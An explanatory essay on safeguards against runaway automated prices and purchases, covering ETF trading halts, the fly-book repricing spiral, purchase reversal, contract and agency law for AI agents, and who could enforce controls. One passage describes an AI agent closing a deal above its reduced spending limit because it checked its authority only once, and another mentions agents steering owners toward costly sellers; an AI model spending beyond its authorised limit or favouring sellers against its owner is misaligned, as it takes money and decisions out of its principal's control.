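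One safeguard seems to have set off another. Nearly half of the shares held by exchange-traded funds did not start trading at the New York Stock Exchange's open, because of rules meant to prevent a catastrophic sell-off. Traders therefore lacked the outside prices they needed to value the funds. Fund prices fell rapidly, which triggered the halts.

The SEC's *Cornerstone Analysis of Trading and Market Quality Metrics on August 24, 2015* (2017) gives figures by the consultancy Cornerstone Research for 462 of the funds. Of the 90 that halted at least once, only 16 halted just once, while 50 halted more than four times. One halted 11 times, or nearly an hour in total at five minutes a halt. Repeat halts would have been much rarer if a single pause had been enough for traders to find a reasonable price.

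Three of these funds tracked the same index, the S&P 500, so they should have been worth almost the same per dollar invested. Two stayed fairly close to the index's futures price. The third, IVV, had two trading halts and extreme price swings. Between the halts, the gap between its best buying and selling prices grew to more than 250 times its usual size, compared with about six times for the other two. A program that compared the three before trading could have avoided IVV.

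None of this proves that the halts made things worse. Thinly traded funds halted more often, and they would probably have had trouble that morning under any rules. Cornerstone described its work as exploratory and did not try to separate the effect of halts from their causes. The ICI, the fund industry's trade association, argued that the price limits had worked and blamed flaws in other trading rules. One firm surveyed fund providers, market makers and exchange officials, who agreed that the halt rules needed changing but not on how to change them.

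### A pause in a shop

The fly book gives a reason to doubt that online shops need circuit breakers. Its price rose by 26.8 per cent a round, enough to trigger a pause every time even with a 20 per cent band. But after each five-minute pause, the same two programs would still have been the only sellers of new copies, and the next round would have started from the higher price. Over the roughly 51 rounds of the climb, the pauses would have added about four and a quarter hours, and the book would still have reached $23 million.

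Exchanges pause trading to give other people time to make better offers. On a bookshop page, nobody is waiting to sell a rare book for $106. The fly book's price stayed absurd for at least ten days, so a five-minute pause would hardly have helped. A retail pause would have to last until a person had confirmed the price, which would make it a listing filter.

A shop can delay a sale for longer than an exchange can halt trading, though, because the delay does less harm. An investor who can't sell during a crash may lose money every minute, while a shopper who can't buy one overpriced book for two days loses very little and can buy another copy elsewhere. A marketplace could hold any automated order at several times the product's normal price until the buyer confirms it, and let every other order through. This would restore the human pause for extreme prices, but it wouldn't catch smaller increases,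 such as a book that normally costs $106 and now costs $140.

### Getting the money back

When earlier safeguards fail, someone may still be able to reverse the purchase. Desai and Riedl (2026) argue in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* that online shopping already has strong institutions for this. Card companies protect buyers, and large marketplaces add their own guarantees. In 2009, one of the two ordered a pair of DVDs from an outside seller on Amazon, and they never came. He was mostly afraid that a rogue seller had his card number, but Amazon told him that it never passes card numbers to sellers.

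These protections suit theft and non-delivery better than overpayment. If a program buys a $40 book for $300 and the book arrives in good condition, the seller has delivered what it offered. The cardholder can't say that the book never came, and will struggle to call the payment unauthorised after giving the program permission to pay. Signed permissions such as those in AP2 make it clearer whether a payment was authorised, which helps the buyer if the program went over its cap and the seller if there was no cap.

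Some payments, such as stablecoin transfers, are meant to be final. There is usually no card company to appeal to, so the buyer depends on the recipient to send the money back. Reid and colleagues treat the difficulty of reversing a transaction as a general risk when one company's software deals with another company. Once the other side has acted on a purchase, by shipping goods or hiring subcontractors, the buyer's firm can't reverse it alone. It has to rely on cooperation, a contract or a court, all of which are slow.

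They suggest a clearance period between agreeing a purchase and completing it, during which either firm's staff can stop it. This would have stopped B2C2's program from selling about a third of its disputed bitcoin before anyone at the company was awake. But it could hurt sellers, because an automated buyer could order the same printer from five shops, wait for a price cut, and cancel four of the orders. Each shop would have set a printer aside for a customer who was unlikely to want it. Allowing cancellation only when the price is far from normal would avoid most of this.

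Sellers also need to know in advance which sales can be undone. After May 2010 the SEC approved rules that required the exchanges to state beforehand how and when they would cancel trades. Quoine could not rely in court on its warning about "aberrant" values, partly because it had not given such notice.

### What the law does with a program's mistake

American law accepted contracts made by software long before AI agents existed. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a 1999 model statute that nearly every state has adopted, provides that two programs can form a binding contract even if no person knew of it or reviewed the terms. So a purchase isn't invalid just because no person decided to make it.

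The best-known rule in Section 10 of the act, which deals with errors, protects an individual who makes a mistake while dealing with another party's software, such as typing 100 instead of 10, if the software gave no chance to prevent or correct it. The individual must report the mistake promptly after discovering it, take reasonable steps to return what they received, and not have benefited from it. Sellers can't remove this protection through their terms. The rule is one reason for sellers to show shoppers a confirmation page.

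This rule fits an automated buyer badly, because it protects against a mistake that a person makes in dealing with a program, and here two programs dealt with each other. The owner's mistake, if there was one, was to give the buying program poor instructions. Another part of section 10 covers a record that changes or goes wrong in transmission. If the two sides agreed on a procedure to detect errors and only one of them followed it, that side can escape the consequences of an error that the procedure would have caught. This could help when an order for 10 arrives as an order for 100, but a price of $18.65 million that arrives exactly as the seller's program sent it contains no such error. The ordinary law of mistake and the parties' contract govern everything else.

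In 2024 the United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) adopted a model law on automated contracting, which has no force until a country enacts it. Unless the parties have agreed otherwise, the model law attributes an automated system's actions to the person who uses it for that purpose. But the other party can't rely on an action if the system's user could not reasonably have expected it and the other party knew, or should have known, that the user didn't expect it.

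If a buyer's program had paid $18.65 million for the fly book, the buyer would have a good case on the second point, since any bookseller should know that nobody expects to pay that. The first point is harder, because a seller could reply that someone who uses a program with no price cap should expect it to pay any price. A buyer who had set a $60 cap that the program ignored would be in a much better position, so a cap may be useful evidence even when it fails. If the program had paid $300, neither point would be easy to prove.

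This test seems closer to Mance's dissent in the Quoine case than to the majority's view, because it depends on the surprising action as well as on what a programmer had in mind when writing the code. That makes it easier to apply to AI agents, whose behaviour nobody chose in detail.

Courts may have little sympathy for a seller whose software makes a mistake. Desai and Riedl describe a case in which Air Canada's chatbot wrongly told a customer in 2022 that he could get a discount. The airline argued that it wasn't liable for what the chatbot said, but a Canadian tribunal disagreed. The discount was plausible, though, so the customer had no reason to suspect an error. The airline would have had a stronger case if the chatbot had offered him a transatlantic flight for a penny.

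### Agency law as a list of things to prevent

The law of agency governs people who act for others, such as an employee who buys supplies for a firm. Some scholars want to apply it directly to AI agents, but Desai and Riedl disagree. Most human agents stay within their authority because they may otherwise have to pay for the deal personally or lose their wages, but software has no wages to lose. Desai and Riedl would use agency law as a list of problems to prevent and look to software engineering for the solutions.

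Agency law protects the seller as well as the buyer. If buyers could keep every good bargain their agents made and disown every bad one, sellers would avoid dealing with agents. That is the strongest reason against a general right to undo automated purchases. Under agency law, whether a sale binds the buyer depends on what the seller knew about the agent's authority. The seller often has to guess how much authority a human agent has, but Desai and Riedl note that software can be required to disclose this.

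A seller who learns a program's limit can push the price toward it, as sellers did in the bargaining experiments. AP2 reduces this risk by hiding the payment limit from the merchant when a separate firm checks it.

Desai and Riedl's main reason for calm is that a program can't buy anything unless the seller's systems cooperate. This protects against orders the seller doesn't want to fill, such as one for a thousand pizzas. It is less convincing for spirals, because a seller whose price is a hundred times too high will be glad to cooperate. Desai and Riedl also propose training AI agents to follow something like a human agent's duty of loyalty, and making them explain themselves so that owners can step in before or after a purchase. Loyalty might make an agent question a $300 book, but an explanation helps only if the owner reads it.

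In *Consumer Protection Law Was Not Built for Robot Shoppers*, published in The Regulatory Review, the law professors Bartholomew and Samuel Becher make the related complaint that consumer law relies on disclosure, which assumes that a person is reading and thinking. Their proposals include audited labels showing which sellers an agent favours, and an "off button" for purchases with personal or political meaning. The labels could expose an agent that steers its owner towards expensive sellers, but neither measure would catch an agent that overpays without favouring any seller.

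### A duty not to be gullible

Schwartz would put the responsibility on sellers. He calls a repricer gullible if it follows competitors' prices and nothing else, and his example is the fly book. He argues that a person with a simple pricing strategy would never match a rise from $100 to $23 million, because people notice when a strategy goes obviously wrong. He concludes that someone who replaces that judgement with a program should be legally required to make sure the program isn't unreasonably easy to mislead, much as some proposals would make companies liable for software that is too easy to hack.

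Schwartz's test is whether the program can respond to deadweight loss, the value lost when a high price prevents sales that would have benefited both sides. A program that only copies a rival fails, but one that experiments with lower prices and responds to the change in profit would probably pass. Schwartz thinks nearly all the repricing rules now available on Amazon and Walmart's marketplace would fail.

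In the United States, creating the duty would probably take an act of Congress. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can already act against unfair treatment of consumers, but Schwartz thinks that covering easily fooled repricers would stretch this power too far. He would have the FTC enforce the new duty, without private lawsuits. The agency wouldn't have to pursue thousands of small shops, because the duty would also bind the marketplaces and software companies that supply the repricers.

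He answers three objections. Small sellers might give up repricing, but most use tools that a marketplace provides, and the marketplace can improve them. Sellers might all move to the same few software suppliers, whose similar programs could then collude, but the market is probably concentrated already. Courts might find gullibility hard to define, so he would punish only the simplest copying rules.

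Schwartz's duty also works only if buyers refuse high prices, a difficulty that matters more when software does the buying. His better repricer learns that its price is too high because customers stop buying. Automated buyers with sensible price caps would send that signal clearly, but a few buyers that accept any price can make an absurd price the most profitable one. A program that follows profit would then pass Schwartz's test and still charge too much.

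### Who could apply these rules

Reid and colleagues sort their controls by who can use them. In a shared marketplace, one company can set the terms for everybody, which nobody can do on the open internet. The table lists the controls most relevant to bad prices, and its last column extends Reid and colleagues' reasoning to the open internet.

| Control | In a shared marketplace | On the open internet |
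|---|---|---|
| A person reviews purchases above a set value | The buyer's firm | The buyer's firm |
| A delay between an agent's decision and the transaction | The marketplace | The buyer's firm, for its own agent only |
| Both agents restate the terms before committing | The marketplace | Only firms that have adopted the same standard |
| A pause when many agents suddenly act alike | The marketplace | Nobody |
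| A clearance period | The marketplace | Only if the seller agrees |
| A procedure for disputes | The marketplace | Card companies and courts |

The safeguard in the first row looks the most dependable because it needs no one else's consent. But it gives up some of the speed that led the firm to use an agent, and it fails when purchases arrive faster than staff can read them. Even a correct limit can fail if the agent doesn't check it again before paying. In one of Reid and colleagues' examples, a company mistakenly allows its agent to spend $20,000 on servers, then cuts the limit to $10,000 during several days of negotiation. The agent checked its authority only at the start, so it closes a deal above the new limit. Software that reread the limit just before paying would have prevented this.

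The pause in the fourth row is the closest to a stock market's circuit breaker. In the example given, an insurer cuts its price slightly, attracts a rush of customers' agents and raises its price in response. The agents then all rush to the next insurer, which does the same. A price cap set by any one customer would not stop this, because every price may be reasonable. A marketplace could detect the whole pattern and slow it down.

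Exchanges could adopt such rules because a regulator could bring them together and approve the same rule for all of them. Online shops have no similar regulator, which is a serious objection to applying the rules there. But American share trading was also divided among separate organisations, and nine exchanges and the brokers' self-regulatory body each had to change their own rulebooks to ban stub quotes. Even with a regulator, differences in how exchanges responded made the disruption on 24 August 2015 worse, according to Compliance Week's *Exchanges join forces to harmonize trading halts* (2016), and the exchanges were still working on a common approach a year later.

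Retail needs less coordination than that. If one exchange pauses a share and another doesn't, panicked selling moves to the second exchange, whereas shoppers turned away from a $23 million textbook will probably find a cheaper copy elsewhere. Both sellers of the fly book were on Amazon, so Amazon could have stopped that loop by itself. A loop between two websites is harder to stop because each operator sees only its own half. The buyer's bank or card network may then be the only party able to question the price, because it handles payments to both sites.

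Marketplaces often earn more when prices are higher, which weakens the case for relying on them to limit prices. In a case that survived a motion to dismiss in 2024, the FTC alleges that Amazon ran a program called Project Nessie, which predicted when rival shops' software would follow a price increase and raised Amazon's own prices accordingly. The FTC puts the extra profit at over a billion dollars. A company in that position would still have good reason to remove a $23 million textbook, because the listing is embarrassing and nobody will buy it, but it would have much less reason to remove one priced at $140.
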